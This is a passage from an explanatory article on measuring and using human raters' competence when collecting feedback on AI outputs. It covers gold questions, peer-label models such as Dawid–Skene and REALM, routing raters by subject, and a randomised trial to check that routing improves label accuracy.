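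Programs can also produce gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which programs supplied more gold questions without raising costs. For AI outputs, a program might change the dose in an answer that a pharmacist has approved, and raters would be asked to choose between the two versions, with the original as the correct choice. The pharmacist would still need to check that the new dose is wrong.

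Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested visible gold with crowdworkers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. They compared five ways of improving the work, including higher pay for harder images, bonuses and splitting up the task, and found that only visible gold helped. Their best version tested workers at the start and throughout, with warnings and bonuses that depended on the results. It raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible gold.

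Visible gold makes competence harder to measure because the rater changes during the test. Someone who gets two of the first five questions right and all of the next five averages 70%, although they scored 40% at the beginning and 100% at the end. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) warn in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* that the examples can also bias later answers. If the short answer is correct in every visible medical question, raters may simply learn to choose short answers.

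### How many gold questions to use

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, work out the best number for raters who estimate continuous quantities, such as prices. In their simplest model, rater j's estimate of item i is

x_ij = μ_i + b_j + noise

where μ_i is the true value and b_j is the rater's bias. Each rater answers ℓ items, of which k are gold questions. The developer estimates every rater's bias from the gold questions alone, subtracts it from the rater's other answers, and averages the corrected answers for each item. The mean squared error of these averages is

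(σ²/r)·(1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the number of raters per ordinary item. Another gold question reduces 1/k, but it also replaces an ordinary label and so lowers r. The best compromise is close to the square root of ℓ. A rater who gives 400 labels should therefore answer about 20 gold questions. The exact number matters little, since the formula puts the error within about 3% of its minimum for anything from 10 to 40.

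If raters differ in noise as well as bias, the rule becomes √(3ℓ), or about 35 gold questions for 400 labels. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that the theory's predictions closely matched results on simulated data, students' guesses at the prices of household goods, and forecasts of American football games.

Three of the rule's assumptions matter for AI outputs: the answers are continuous quantities instead of choices, the developer estimates competence from gold questions alone, and the 400 labels include the gold ones. The rule minimizes the error in the combined answers, not in each rater's score. With twenty gold questions, each rater's score still has the standard error of about 9 percentage points calculated earlier. That may be precise enough for weighting votes but is a poor basis for dismissing a rater.

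The paper doesn't apply the rule to separate topics, so doing that is an extrapolation. If a rater's 400 labels are split equally among 20 topics and each topic needs its own score, the rule gives about 4.5 gold questions per topic (the square root of 20), or about 90 in all. Testing would take up 22% of the rater's labels instead of 5%, and each topic score would still have a standard error of about 19 points. For 200 raters, the tests would use 18,000 of 80,000 labels.

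A joint model needs far fewer gold questions because it estimates raters and items together from all the labels. In a simplified case with as many raters as ordinary items, the best number of gold questions is about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of labels per rater and n is the number of ordinary items. With 400 labels per rater and 10,000 items, that is four. As n grows, the number falls to one, and the model needs that one only because all raters might share a bias. If everyone scores one point too high, the labels look the same as if all the outputs were one point better. But Liu, Steyvers and Ihler warn that the joint model may perform poorly when its assumptions are wrong.

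### Golden questions for preference comparisons

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for gold questions about AI outputs. The answer should be certain, because when people are evenly split on a comparison, their answers can't distinguish a careful rater from a guesser. The question should also have the same format as the other questions and come from the same kind of material, so that raters treat it the same way.

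To find questions with known answers, the developer uses a reward model to estimate the probability that people will prefer the first of two answers to the second. A comparison is more certain the further this probability is from one half. The developer selects the most certain comparisons, and human experts can then remove unsuitable ones. In most of six preference datasets, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

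Liu, Cai and colleagues tested these questions with 90 annotators on Prolific. They also tested a common survey attention check, questions with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared the accuracy on ordinary items of annotators who got every test question right and those who made at least one mistake. The difference was larger when the test used real comparisons than when it used instructions.

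This supports using real comparisons instead of attention checks, but it doesn't show that real comparisons measure knowledge. The theory behind them treats differences between raters as differences in effort. Most people probably also get the right answer on comparisons where a reward model strongly favors one response. More seriously, the 90% refers to agreement with people's preferences, not with facts. A reward model trained on lay readers' preferences could favor the long, wrong answer about the painkiller with high confidence, and the comparison would then enter the gold set with that answer marked as correct.

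Raters may also adapt to the test. Suppose the developer pays a bonus to everyone who passes. If raters' effort were fixed, adding gold questions would soon make the outcome almost certain, but a rater who expects to pass comfortably can work less and still probably pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when the developer sets the bonus to keep effort at the desired level, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions would cut the variance to about 42% of its earlier value. They recommend using from a few tens of questions up to a hundred, because raters can more easily attack a test with very few.

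### Using a rater's record in other topics

When gold questions in a new topic are scarce, a rater's accuracy elsewhere can supplement them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, assume that accuracies in different topics follow a joint normal distribution. With one earlier topic, the prediction is

expected accuracy = μ_T + ρ·(σ_T/σ_1)·(h − μ_1)

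where h is the rater's accuracy in the earlier topic, μ_1 and μ_T are the average accuracies in the earlier and new topics, σ_1 and σ_T are the standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation. In one experiment, workers averaged 70% at identifying elephants, with a standard deviation of 22 points, and 55% at identifying petunias, with a standard deviation of 17. The estimated correlation was 0.65. A worker who scored 92% on elephants therefore has an expected accuracy of 66% on petunias. Individual workers would still differ from their predictions by about 13 points, so they would need gold questions too.

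In the full method, workers answer gold questions in rounds and then see the correct answers. After each round, the system combines their results with their records in other topics, allows for what they are likely to learn, and keeps the better half. Sun and colleagues tested it on 27 volunteers who identified petunias and 35 who identified Lenten roses:

| Accuracy on ordinary items | Petunias | Lenten roses |
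|---|---|---|
| Workers chosen by gold scores alone | 76.4% | 95.6% |
| Workers chosen by the full method | 79.8% | 96.1% |
| The best workers, chosen with hindsight | 91.4% | 100% |

The groups are too small to establish gains of this size. Learning made a much bigger difference. After one batch of ten questions with answers, the average accuracy of all workers rose from 55% to 79% on petunias and from 65% to 85% on Lenten roses. The paper calculates that training is worthwhile once a worker judges 2.3 to 3.3 ordinary items for every training question. However, ten examples won't teach someone a subject like pharmacology.

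Accuracy on Lenten roses had an estimated correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on English marigolds, which people also recognise by shape, but only 0.23 with Peruvian lilies and 0.10 with red foxes. This pattern is plausible, but estimates from 35 people are very uncertain, and the algorithm started from random correlations between 0 and 1. A developer who wants to predict a rater's skill in law from their record in medicine would need to measure the correlation between the two on many more raters.

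### Recognised, wrong and easy questions

Raters who recognise gold questions can answer them carefully and put less effort into the rest. Such a rater could score 95% on gold questions and 60% on everything else. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues point out that a small pool of gold questions leads to repeats, which workers can flag to one another. A developer can make gold questions harder to recognise by drawing them from real outputs and replacing them regularly. Peer labels can also help detect these raters, because they will agree with reliable raters much more often on gold questions than on ordinary items of similar difficulty.

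Some answer keys are wrong. If one key in ten is wrong at random, a rater with a true accuracy of 90% has an expected score of 82%, and one with 60% has 58%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. *SemStyle* revised or removed a few gold questions that workers consistently missed, and also let workers challenge an answer.

But deleting every question that most raters miss would also delete the painkiller question, which has the right key. The developer can distinguish a wrong key from a hard question by checking who misses it. If raters who do well on the other medical gold questions also miss this one, the key is probably wrong. If they get it right and the others don't, the question is separating stronger raters from weaker ones, as intended. A specialist should read the arguments on both sides before anyone changes the key.

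Questions can also be too easy to measure expertise. Suppose a pharmacist gets 98% of easy medical questions right and a copy editor gets 95%. On a 20-question test, their scores would differ by 0.6 of a question on average, which is too small to detect. On 20 pairs where the wrong answer is the more polished one, the pharmacist might get 18 right and the editor four. But a test of only such pairs would exaggerate the gap between them, because the editor may do well on most medical outputs. The share of misleading pairs in the test should therefore be similar to their share in the real work.

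### Gold scores and peer estimates compared

| | Gold questions | Peer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Specialists settle each answer, and the raters' test answers add no new labels | Several raters judge the same items, but their labels are also useful |
| Main source of bias | Wrong keys, or questions unlike the real work | Errors that several raters share |
| Variance | Low per label, but there are few labels | High per label, but there are many labels |
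| Coverage of topics | Only topics for which someone has settled answers | Any topic where enough informative raters share items |
| Gaming | Recognising and sharing the questions | Copying, coordinating or using several accounts |

The rows on bias and variance favor different methods. In the earlier three-rater example, 100 shared items measured the best rater about as precisely as 14 or 15 gold questions. At that rate, 400 shared items are as precise as about 58 gold questions, well above the 20 that the square-root rule recommends. Peer labels can therefore give the more precise estimate if raters' errors are independent. If the errors aren't independent, the estimate is biased, and more peer labels make the developer more confident in it without removing the bias.

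Studies that estimated the same raters' reliability with and without an answer key are fairly encouraging. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler cite two, from 1987 and 2012, as evidence that estimates made without a key can be almost as good as those made with one, and much better than people's ratings of themselves. Tests by Joglekar and colleagues also support peer-based estimates, since most of the intervals contained the measured error rates. But most raters in these tasks were competent, and that is the condition most in doubt when raters judge polished answers in specialised topics.

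A recent test comes from Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*. REALM trains a language model on raters' labels and estimates each rater's reliability at the same time, without gold questions. It assumes that rater i gives label y to question Q with probability

w_i·P(y | Q) + (1 − w_i)/K

where P(y | Q) is the language model's probability for that label and K is the number of possible labels. The weight w_i is 1 for a rater who follows the model's predictions and 0 for one who guesses. (The paper calls it β, but it isn't the rationality parameter.) When the model is sure of the right answer, the rater's accuracy is w_i + (1 − w_i)/K, so a weight of 0.3 means 65% on a two-choice question.

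Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three raters with true accuracies of 90%, 50% and 10%. Converted into accuracies by this formula, the learned weights give:

| Dataset | Choices | Rater at 90% | Rater at 50% | Rater at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 91% | 51% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 87% | 50% | 27% |
| ARC | 4 | 96% | 78% | 41% |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 99% | 88% | 33% |
| PIQA | 2 | 65% | 51% | 50% |

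REALM ranks the raters correctly on every dataset. On RiddleSense and OpenBookQA, its estimates for the better two raters are close to the true values. On ARC and PubMedQA, it greatly overestimates the middle rater. It overestimates the worst rater on every dataset because the weight can't fall below zero, so it can't represent someone who does worse than guessing.

The result on PIQA matters most here because preference comparisons also have two choices. The best rater is right 90% of the time but appears to be right only 65% of the time, so a developer with a 70% cutoff would dismiss every rater. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that with two choices, a rater's errors are hard to distinguish from the model's own uncertainty. They advise against using the weights as estimates of accuracy, particularly for unreliable raters.

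They also used four datasets with real workers, including two in which over 4,000 people judged comments on Wikipedia. They report that the learned weights followed each worker's agreement with the gold answers, but give no figures. The test was also easier than a real project because they kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the gold answers, and separating those two groups is easier than ranking people in the middle.

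REALM also did better than Dawid–Skene when most raters were unreliable. With one simulated rater at 90% and two at 10%, a language model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels got 19% to 35% of the test questions right, depending on the dataset, while one trained with REALM got 39% to 65%. REALM may have done better because the language model started with some information about the questions, which would help in much the same way as gold. But with nine raters at 10% on PIQA, REALM's accuracy fell to 44%, which is worse than guessing. And if the language model is biased towards polished prose, that bias would favour raters who share it.

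### Anchoring the peer estimates with gold questions

A developer can combine the two kinds of evidence by using a few gold questions per topic to anchor a model of all the peer labels:

1. In each topic, draw about five outputs at random from the real work. Have specialists settle the answers and write down their reasons.
2. Mix these outputs with the ordinary ones, and have every rater in the topic judge them.
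3. Fit the Dawid–Skene model to all the labels in the topic. For each gold question, fix the probability of the correct answer at 1. Start EM from the raters' gold scores, moderated by a prior, instead of from the majority vote.
4. Compare each rater's estimate with their gold score, and look for clusters of raters who agree with one another unusually often.
5. If the two kinds of evidence conflict, have specialists settle more outputs, chosen from those on which the clusters disagree.
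6. If these checks favour the minority, count raters who make the same errors as one vote, and base their competence on the checked outputs.

Even a few gold questions can correct the mirror solution. On the batch of polished medical answers, the raters' true accuracies are 90%, 30% and 20%, and the mirror solution puts them at 10%, 70% and 80%. Suppose only the pharmacist gets a gold question right. The probability of this result is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 under the true solution and 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006 under the mirror solution. One question with this result therefore favours the true solution by 84 to 1, and two favour it by about 7,000 to 1.

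Gold questions are much less effective against a shared misconception. In the earlier example of 200 medical answers, two novices usually make the same mistakes and the expert is always right. From peer labels alone, the Dawid–Skene model estimates the novices' accuracy at 97% and the expert's at 61%. If the developer adds 20 gold questions, and the expert gets all 20 right while each novice gets 12, the estimates are still 94% for the novices and 64% for the expert. When the novices agree and the expert dissents, the model gives the novices a 99% chance of being right. With 100 gold questions and the same proportions correct, that chance is still about 80%.

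The model still assumes independent errors, and starting EM from the gold scores doesn't help because the estimates drift back. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler warn of this danger in joint models with wrong assumptions, and the last three steps are meant to guard against it.

The developer could instead estimate competence from the 20 gold questions. With a prior equivalent to seven right answers out of ten, the expert's estimate is 27/30, or 90%, and each novice's is 19/30, or 63%. If the expert and the novices disagree, the expert then has a 75% chance of being right, or 84% if the novices count as one vote.

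The developer can still use the peer labels to choose which answers the specialists should check. Suppose a specialist checks ten of the 75 answers on which the expert disagreed with both novices and finds the expert right each time. The specialist also checks a few of the 115 unanimous answers and finds no errors. If the developer weights these results by the size of each group, each novice's estimate falls to the true figure of 60%. The weighting is necessary because the novices would score zero on the disputed answers alone.

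The expert was right in all ten checks, but with so few checks, the expert's true accuracy on the disputed answers could be as low as 69%. Even then, each novice's accuracy would be about 72%, far below the 97% from the peer labels.

Gold questions correct the competence estimates only if they cover what the raters get wrong. If the novices are wrong about painkillers and all the medical gold questions are about antibiotics, the novices will still score well. In a topic with no gold questions, the estimates depend entirely on peer labels, so correcting the estimates for medicine does not correct those for law.

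## Assigning raters to AI outputs

A developer with separate estimates of each rater's competence in medicine and law can send each output to the raters most likely to judge it correctly. In recent papers, AI developers describe a simpler method in which they sort raters into broad subject groups before the work starts, mostly by qualifications and entry tests.

### How developers match raters to subjects now

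*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA set rater requirements by subject for a public dataset of over 40,000 preference comparisons. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. Two outside companies recruited and managed the more than 6,400 raters, who could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

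The finished dataset had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues credit this high agreement partly to strict recruitment, but they also filtered the labels. Three to five people judged each comparison, and the researchers kept only the three labels that agreed most. They then dropped comparisons on which even those three were far apart. If five raters chose between two options, at least three would always agree, so this filter would produce perfect agreement even if everyone guessed. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale the raters used, but we still can't tell from the kappa whether the degrees helped. It was 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.896 for general questions, where the entry requirements were lower. The filter could also delete a specialist's label. If a pharmacist strongly prefers the short answer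 about the painkiller and four other raters prefer the long one, only labels for the long one remain.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on realistic work from 44 occupations. OpenAI required the professionals who wrote the tasks to have at least four years of experience in the occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled pieces of work by people and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Without grades from people outside the occupation, this figure doesn't show how much it helped to match experts to tasks by occupation.

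Language skills are easier to test directly. *MENLO* (2025), a study of AI answers in 47 languages, used three raters per language who had passed a fluency test. In 43 of the languages, it added an expert who had passed a half-hour interview. The researchers compared the expert's labels with the other raters' labels and found severe errors and blind spots.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can be much vaguer. In a passage that the website ConductAtlas quotes from the crowd worker section of the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says it finds workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage covers fair pay and safe working conditions, but not how workers are matched to subjects. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI lists information from "human trainers" among the training data, but doesn't explain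 in that passage how it chooses them.

In their survey of task assignment, Hettiachchi and colleagues report that typical crowdsourcing platforms assigned individual questions at random or in turn. They also warn that when matching relies on what workers say about themselves, workers can enter false details to gain an advantage, and less competent workers tend to overestimate their own performance. A self-reported degree or job title is therefore most useful as a starting estimate for a new rater.

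### What routing can gain

Suppose three raters judge medical outputs with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and make their errors independently. If the developer sends each item to one of them at random, the answer is right 70% of the time. If all three judge every item and the majority decides, it is right 79% of the time. If the developer sends every item to the first rater, it is right 90% of the time, and this takes a third as many labels as the majority vote.

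The majority vote does worse because it counts all raters equally, whereas the Dawid–Skene model weights them by their log-odds of being right. With two equally common answers, the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], are 2.20 for the first rater and 0.41 for each of the others. The two weaker raters have a combined weight of 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows the first rater and, like that rater, is right 90% of the time.

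Two equally good raters can overrule a rater with a competence of 0.9 only if each is right more than 75% of the time. With competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, a majority vote is right 93% of the time, so sending everything to the best rater alone would reduce accuracy. Even labels that can't change the answer help show how certain it is. With competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best rater's answer has a 95% chance of being right if both weaker raters agree with it, and 80% if both disagree.

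These figures assume that the best rater has time for every item. In the earlier example, the pharmacist is right 90% of the time on medicine and 50% on law, and the lawyer has the opposite strengths. If they have 100 items to judge, 80 of them medical, and each has time for 50, the pharmacist takes 50 medical items and the lawyer takes the 20 legal ones and the other 30 medical ones. Overall accuracy is 78%, compared with 90% if every item had gone to the right specialist. A second pharmacist would help this project more than better estimates of the first two raters' accuracy.

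When raters' time is limited, the best rater for an item may be more useful on other items. Suppose rater A is right 95% of the time on medicine and 90% on law, while rater B is right 90% of the time on medicine and 60% on law. There are equal numbers of medical and legal items, and each rater can take half of the total. Giving A the medical items and B the legal ones yields an overall accuracy of 77.5%. Giving A the legal items and B the medical ones yields 90%, even though A is the better rater on medicine. One method in the survey by Hettiachchi and colleagues similarly keeps versatile workers free for other tasks, by assigning the most specialised tasks first and giving them to the workers with the fewest skills.

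### Routing with perfect knowledge of competence

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) tested routing in a simulation of RLHF. The raters, called teachers in the paper, were computer programs that compared short clips of a simulated machine's behaviour. An existing algorithm, PEBBLE, learned a reward model from the comparisons and used it to train the machine. In one task the machine balanced a pole on a moving cart, and in the other a two-legged figure learned to walk.

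There were four teachers, each with a different specialty. A teacher's β was highest for comparisons at the centre of its specialty and lower for comparisons further away. The researchers compared choosing a teacher at random with choosing the one that had the highest β for the comparison. They also tried different ways of choosing the clips. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation:

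| Choice of teacher | Choice of clips | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pairs on which the reward model is unsure | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Pairs on which the reward model is unsure | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | A mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the best teacher more than tripled the reward on the walking task, a much larger difference than chance would explain. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call the improvements on both walking and cartpole significant, but the cartpole difference of 360 has a standard error of about 210, so it could be partly luck.

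The more important limitation is that the algorithm was given every teacher's true β for every comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this would be impossible with people, whose competence is hidden. The experiment therefore measures the gain from knowing competence perfectly, and a developer who has only estimates should expect a smaller gain.

Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's specialty, so even the best available teacher was unreliable on them. The researchers therefore also tried pairs of similar clips, which are more likely to belong to the same specialty. AI outputs can raise the same problem. Judging an answer about whether a hospital is liable for an overdose takes knowledge of both the law and the safe dose, and a lawyer or pharmacist may have only one.

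### When a less accurate rater is more informative

Choosing the most accurate rater makes sense if the developer only needs to know which answer is better. But a reward model scores each answer, so it also has to learn how much better one answer is than another, and a rater who never makes a mistake doesn't provide this information.

Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.25, and answer C is better than D by 2. A rater with a β of 50 chooses A and C almost every time, so the two gaps look the same. A rater with a β of 1 chooses A 56% of the time and C 88% of the time. If the developer knows this rater's β and has many of the rater's choices, they can tell from the error rates that the second gap is larger.

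A rater's choices provide the most information about the size of the gap between two answers when the rater makes some errors. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown number, is β²·P(1 − P) for one choice, where P is the probability of choosing the better answer. For a gap of about 1, it is highest when β is about 2.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of 92%. A rater with a β of 5 is right 99% of the time but provides only 38% as much information.

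Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turn this into a method for choosing raters:

1. Start with a probability for every reward function that might be correct.
2. Draw two items for comparison.
3. For each teacher, use their β to calculate how far the updated probabilities would be from the truth, on average, after hearing the teacher's answer.
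4. Ask the teacher for whom this expected error is lowest, and update the probabilities using Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat until one reward function is almost certain.

In a simulated test of the method, a system learned to recommend restaurants based on cleanliness, spiciness and whether there was vegan food. It could ask any of 21 simulated teachers, with β values from 0 to 4. After 100 questions, the system had learned the reward function more accurately with this method than by choosing teachers at random, always asking the one with the highest β, or always asking the one with a β of 1. At first the method mostly chose teachers with high β values, who could identify the better restaurant. Later it chose less accurate teachers to learn how much better that restaurant was.

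The advantage depends on knowing each rater's β and on errors becoming rarer as the gap grows. Barnett and colleagues note that the formula doesn't account for systematic biases. If a copy editor chooses an answer with the wrong dose because its prose is polished, the error gives no information about how close the two answers are in quality, but the method would treat the choice as evidence that the wrong answer is better. For a question of fact, where the developer needs only the right answer, the more accurate rater is also the more informative one.

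### Taking cost into account

Barnett and colleagues' method accounts for only the next question and assumes that all answers cost the same. Active Teacher Selection, by Freedman and colleagues, also accounts for the cost of each answer and whether to ask anyone at all. It treats the task as a "hidden utility bandit". In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown payouts and sees what the chosen machine pays. In the hidden version, the player sees which item the machine produces but not what the item is worth. At each turn, the player either uses a machine or pays a teacher to compare two items.

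The method estimates how much each item is worth and how often each machine produces it. Before each turn, it simulates many sequences of future choices and takes the action with the highest expected total gain, discounting later gains. It can therefore ask an expensive expert early if the answer will improve many later choices, and stop asking when another answer is unlikely to change its choices.

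Freedman and colleagues tested Active Teacher Selection on a simulated system that recommends conferences to a student. Each day the system either recommends one of three conferences or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 1,000 steps, Active Teacher Selection earned more reward than the other methods and learned the values of the papers most accurately. A version that could choose when to ask a professor, but not which professor to ask, typically failed to identify the best conference.

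In the paper's main example, the choice of which professor to ask is unusually important because two of the three are practically guessing. Asking a professor at random therefore wastes about two thirds of the questions. The kinds of paper differ in value by at most 7, so the professor with a β of 0.01 is right at most 52% of the time. The simpler methods that learned from a fixed number of early questions relied on this professor. Choosing whom to ask would probably help less with a more typical group of raters.

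The paper adds that the 52% professor can sometimes be more informative than the expert, for the reason Barnett and colleagues give. This is true in principle, and a useful rater can make some mistakes, but a rater who is close to guessing would have to answer too many questions. Someone with a β of 0.01 would have to answer about 40,000 to measure a gap with a standard error of 1.

When the researchers charged for the professors' answers, the system asked fewer questions as prices rose. It took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less. The researchers also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a PCR test costing $62. Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A system that never paid for a test earned slightly more during the trial but didn't identify the best vaccine.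 Similarly, a developer who never pays to check raters can save money for a while without learning which ones to choose.

The method works with a small table of possible values, and Freedman and colleagues describe extending it to a neural reward model as a significant engineering challenge. It also assumes that each rater's β is the same for every subject. In their statistical review of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that many methods for choosing raters make this assumption. They describe the general task as choosing the comparison and the rater together.

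None of these three simulations used human raters, so the tests of DOCS on crowdworkers remain better evidence that routing works with people. The simulations are more useful for identifying what a developer should consider. For a simple price comparison, the developer can calculate how many cheaper raters match one expensive rater. If errors are independent, a majority of three raters with 80% accuracy is right 89.6% of the time, about as often as one rater with 90% accuracy. It takes about 40 raters with 60% accuracy to match that one rater. A rater at 90% is therefore worth up to about three times the price of one at 80%, or 40 times the price of one at 60%. If the cheaper raters share a misconception, adding more of them won't correct it.

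### Selection by luck

A perfect score on a short test can easily be luck, so developers who accept only raters with perfect records may still admit weak ones. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), which had 73 people compare computer programs, set such a requirement, accepting only annotators with a passing rate of 100%.

Suppose 50 raters all have a true competence of 0.75 in medicine, and each answers ten gold questions. Each rater has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of getting all ten right, so about three of the 50 will have a perfect score. If the developer repeats the test in 20 topics where every rater's competence is 0.75, about 56 of the 1,000 scores will be perfect.

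The problem remains when some raters really are better than others. Suppose ten of the 50 have a competence of 0.9 and the other 40 have 0.75. On average, 3.5 of the better raters and 2.3 of the others will get ten out of ten. About four in ten of the accepted raters will therefore come from the weaker group, and the test will have rejected most of the better raters.

A routing system that always chooses the raters with the highest scores will correct its overestimates of competence, but not its underestimates of raters it has stopped using. Of the 50 equally competent raters, the three with perfect scores will receive many more items, and their estimates will fall as they make mistakes. About four others will get five or fewer of the ten questions right, and if they receive no more medical items, their estimates will never change.

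### A procedure for routing

Suppose a developer has 50 raters and 2,000 medical comparisons, and has already tested the raters on some gold questions. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside comparisons without a correct answer. For these, the choice of raters depends on the roles that Coyne distinguishes, not on competence scores.
2. Calculate an estimate for each rater with a margin of error, and use the lower end to decide who qualifies. Shrinkage alone isn't enough. If the starting estimate is 75% and counts as 20 labels, a rater with 45 right out of 50 has an estimate of 86%, and one with ten out of ten has 83%. The lower limits, with a 5% chance that the true competence is below them, are about 79% and 72%. If the developer requires at least 75%, only the first rater qualifies for now.
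3. Assign most items to qualified raters, but plan all topics together so that someone with a rare skill has time to use it. If each item goes to one rater, standard software can find the assignment with the highest expected accuracy. It is much harder to choose questions for workers while answers are still coming in. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that finding the best solution to this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly, so the developer will need an approximation.
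4. Reserve about a tenth of the items for exploration. Each of these 200 items goes to its usual rater and to three others chosen at random from the whole group, including those who haven't qualified. This adds 600 labels, or 12 per rater.
5. Limit how much each person does, both per day and as a share of the topic.
6. Escalate the items for which no rater qualifies, and those on which the raters' labels leave too much doubt.

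The exploration items also preserve the overlap that peer estimates need. If each medical item went to only one qualified rater, no two raters would share any items, and the developer could no longer measure agreement or notice when someone's work got worse. Even with the extra labels, each pair of raters shares only about one of the 200 items. That is far too few to compare two raters directly, so the developer has to fit a model such as Dawid–Skene to all the labels together. If some raters qualify and others don't, the overlap should include both groups.

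The developer can explore more with some raters than with others by using Thompson sampling. This method draws a random competence for each rater from the range that fits their record, and assigns the item to the rater with the highest draw. Of the two raters in the second step, the one with ten out of ten would have the higher draw about 38% of the time. As records get longer, the draws vary less, and clearly weaker raters receive fewer items. The developer should still assign some items purely at random, because a rater with a mistakenly low estimate would otherwise wait a long time for another chance. Freedman and colleagues suggest fairness constraints on how questions are allocated, and audits of the estimates for demographic bias, to protect groups whose estimates are too low for reasons other than skill.

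Workload limits matter more once routing works, because the best raters would otherwise receive almost every item. A tired expert may be less accurate than a fresh rater with a lower score. If one person judges most of the medical items, the reward model also learns that person's blind spots. *MPR-GUI* (2025), a project on AI systems that operate software in several languages, limited its annotators to one or two hours a day for two weeks. It also assigned each language at least two lead annotators, chosen for certified proficiency, so no language depended on one person. If ten raters qualify for the 2,000 medical comparisons, each has to judge about 200. At two hours a day, that takes just over eight days if each comparison takes five minutes, and 100 days if each takes an hour, as in GDPval.

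The order of the items also matters. Two methods in the survey by Hettiachchi and colleagues give workers tasks similar to their recent ones, on the assumption that frequent switching makes workers less satisfied and less accurate. Grouping items into short blocks by topic limits switching, and randomizing the order of the blocks keeps tiredness from affecting one topic more than the others.

### When no rater qualifies

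Some items have no suitable rater even if the developer has estimated everyone's competence correctly. The question about the hospital and the overdose requires knowledge of both pharmacology and law. The developer can divide it, asking the pharmacist whether the dose was dangerous and the lawyer who would be liable if it was. If nobody in the group knows a subject, the developer has to find an outside specialist, because unqualified raters may all make the same mistake.

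Disagreement can help identify other items to escalate. With the three raters at 90%, 60% and 60%, the two weaker ones both disagree with the first on 18% of items. The first rater is right on 80% of these, compared with about 92% of the rest. If a specialist judged that 18% correctly, overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 93.6%, but the developer would also have to pay for two extra labels on every item. Extra labels may therefore be worth collecting only in topics where mistakes are serious.

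The specialist should judge the outputs without knowing how the other raters voted, since a large majority could influence the decision. The items can then serve as gold questions, with the specialist's answers as the key and weights that account for difficulty. If no specialist is available, the developer can leave the comparison out of the training data so that the reward model isn't trained on a label that nobody qualified has checked.

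## Checking whether the assignment improved the feedback

A developer who starts sending medical outputs to pharmacists will want to know whether the labels are more accurate than before. Comparing this month's labels with last month's can mislead, because the prompts, the AI models and the raters may all have changed. It is safer to run the old and new assignment methods at the same time, each on randomly chosen items.

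### A randomised trial

The developer can set up the trial like this:

1. Freeze the competence estimates, so that labels from the trial can't change who receives which item.
2. Within each topic, randomly divide the items into a routed group and an unrouted group. Use the estimates to choose raters only in the routed group.
3. Reserve half of every rater's hours for each group, and don't tell raters which group an item belongs to.
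4. Draw a random sample of items from each group. Ask specialists who took no part in the labelling to settle the answers without seeing the labels.
5. Compare the accuracy of the two groups, overall and by topic. Count each item in its original group, even if the intended rater was unavailable and someone else judged it.

The unrouted group should follow whatever method the developer would otherwise use. If medical raters already need a degree, that rule should still apply in the unrouted group. Without it, the developer might credit the estimates with an improvement that the degrees produced.

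Splitting the hours matters because good raters are scarce. In the earlier example, routing gave 78% accuracy because the pharmacist had time for only 50 of the 80 medical items. In a trial with 50 routed items, 40 of them medical, a pharmacist who could spend all the available hours on the routed group could rate all 40, and accuracy would be 90%. The developer would then expect 90% from the full project but get 78%. If the pharmacist can spend only half of those hours on the routed group, accuracy in the trial is also 78%.

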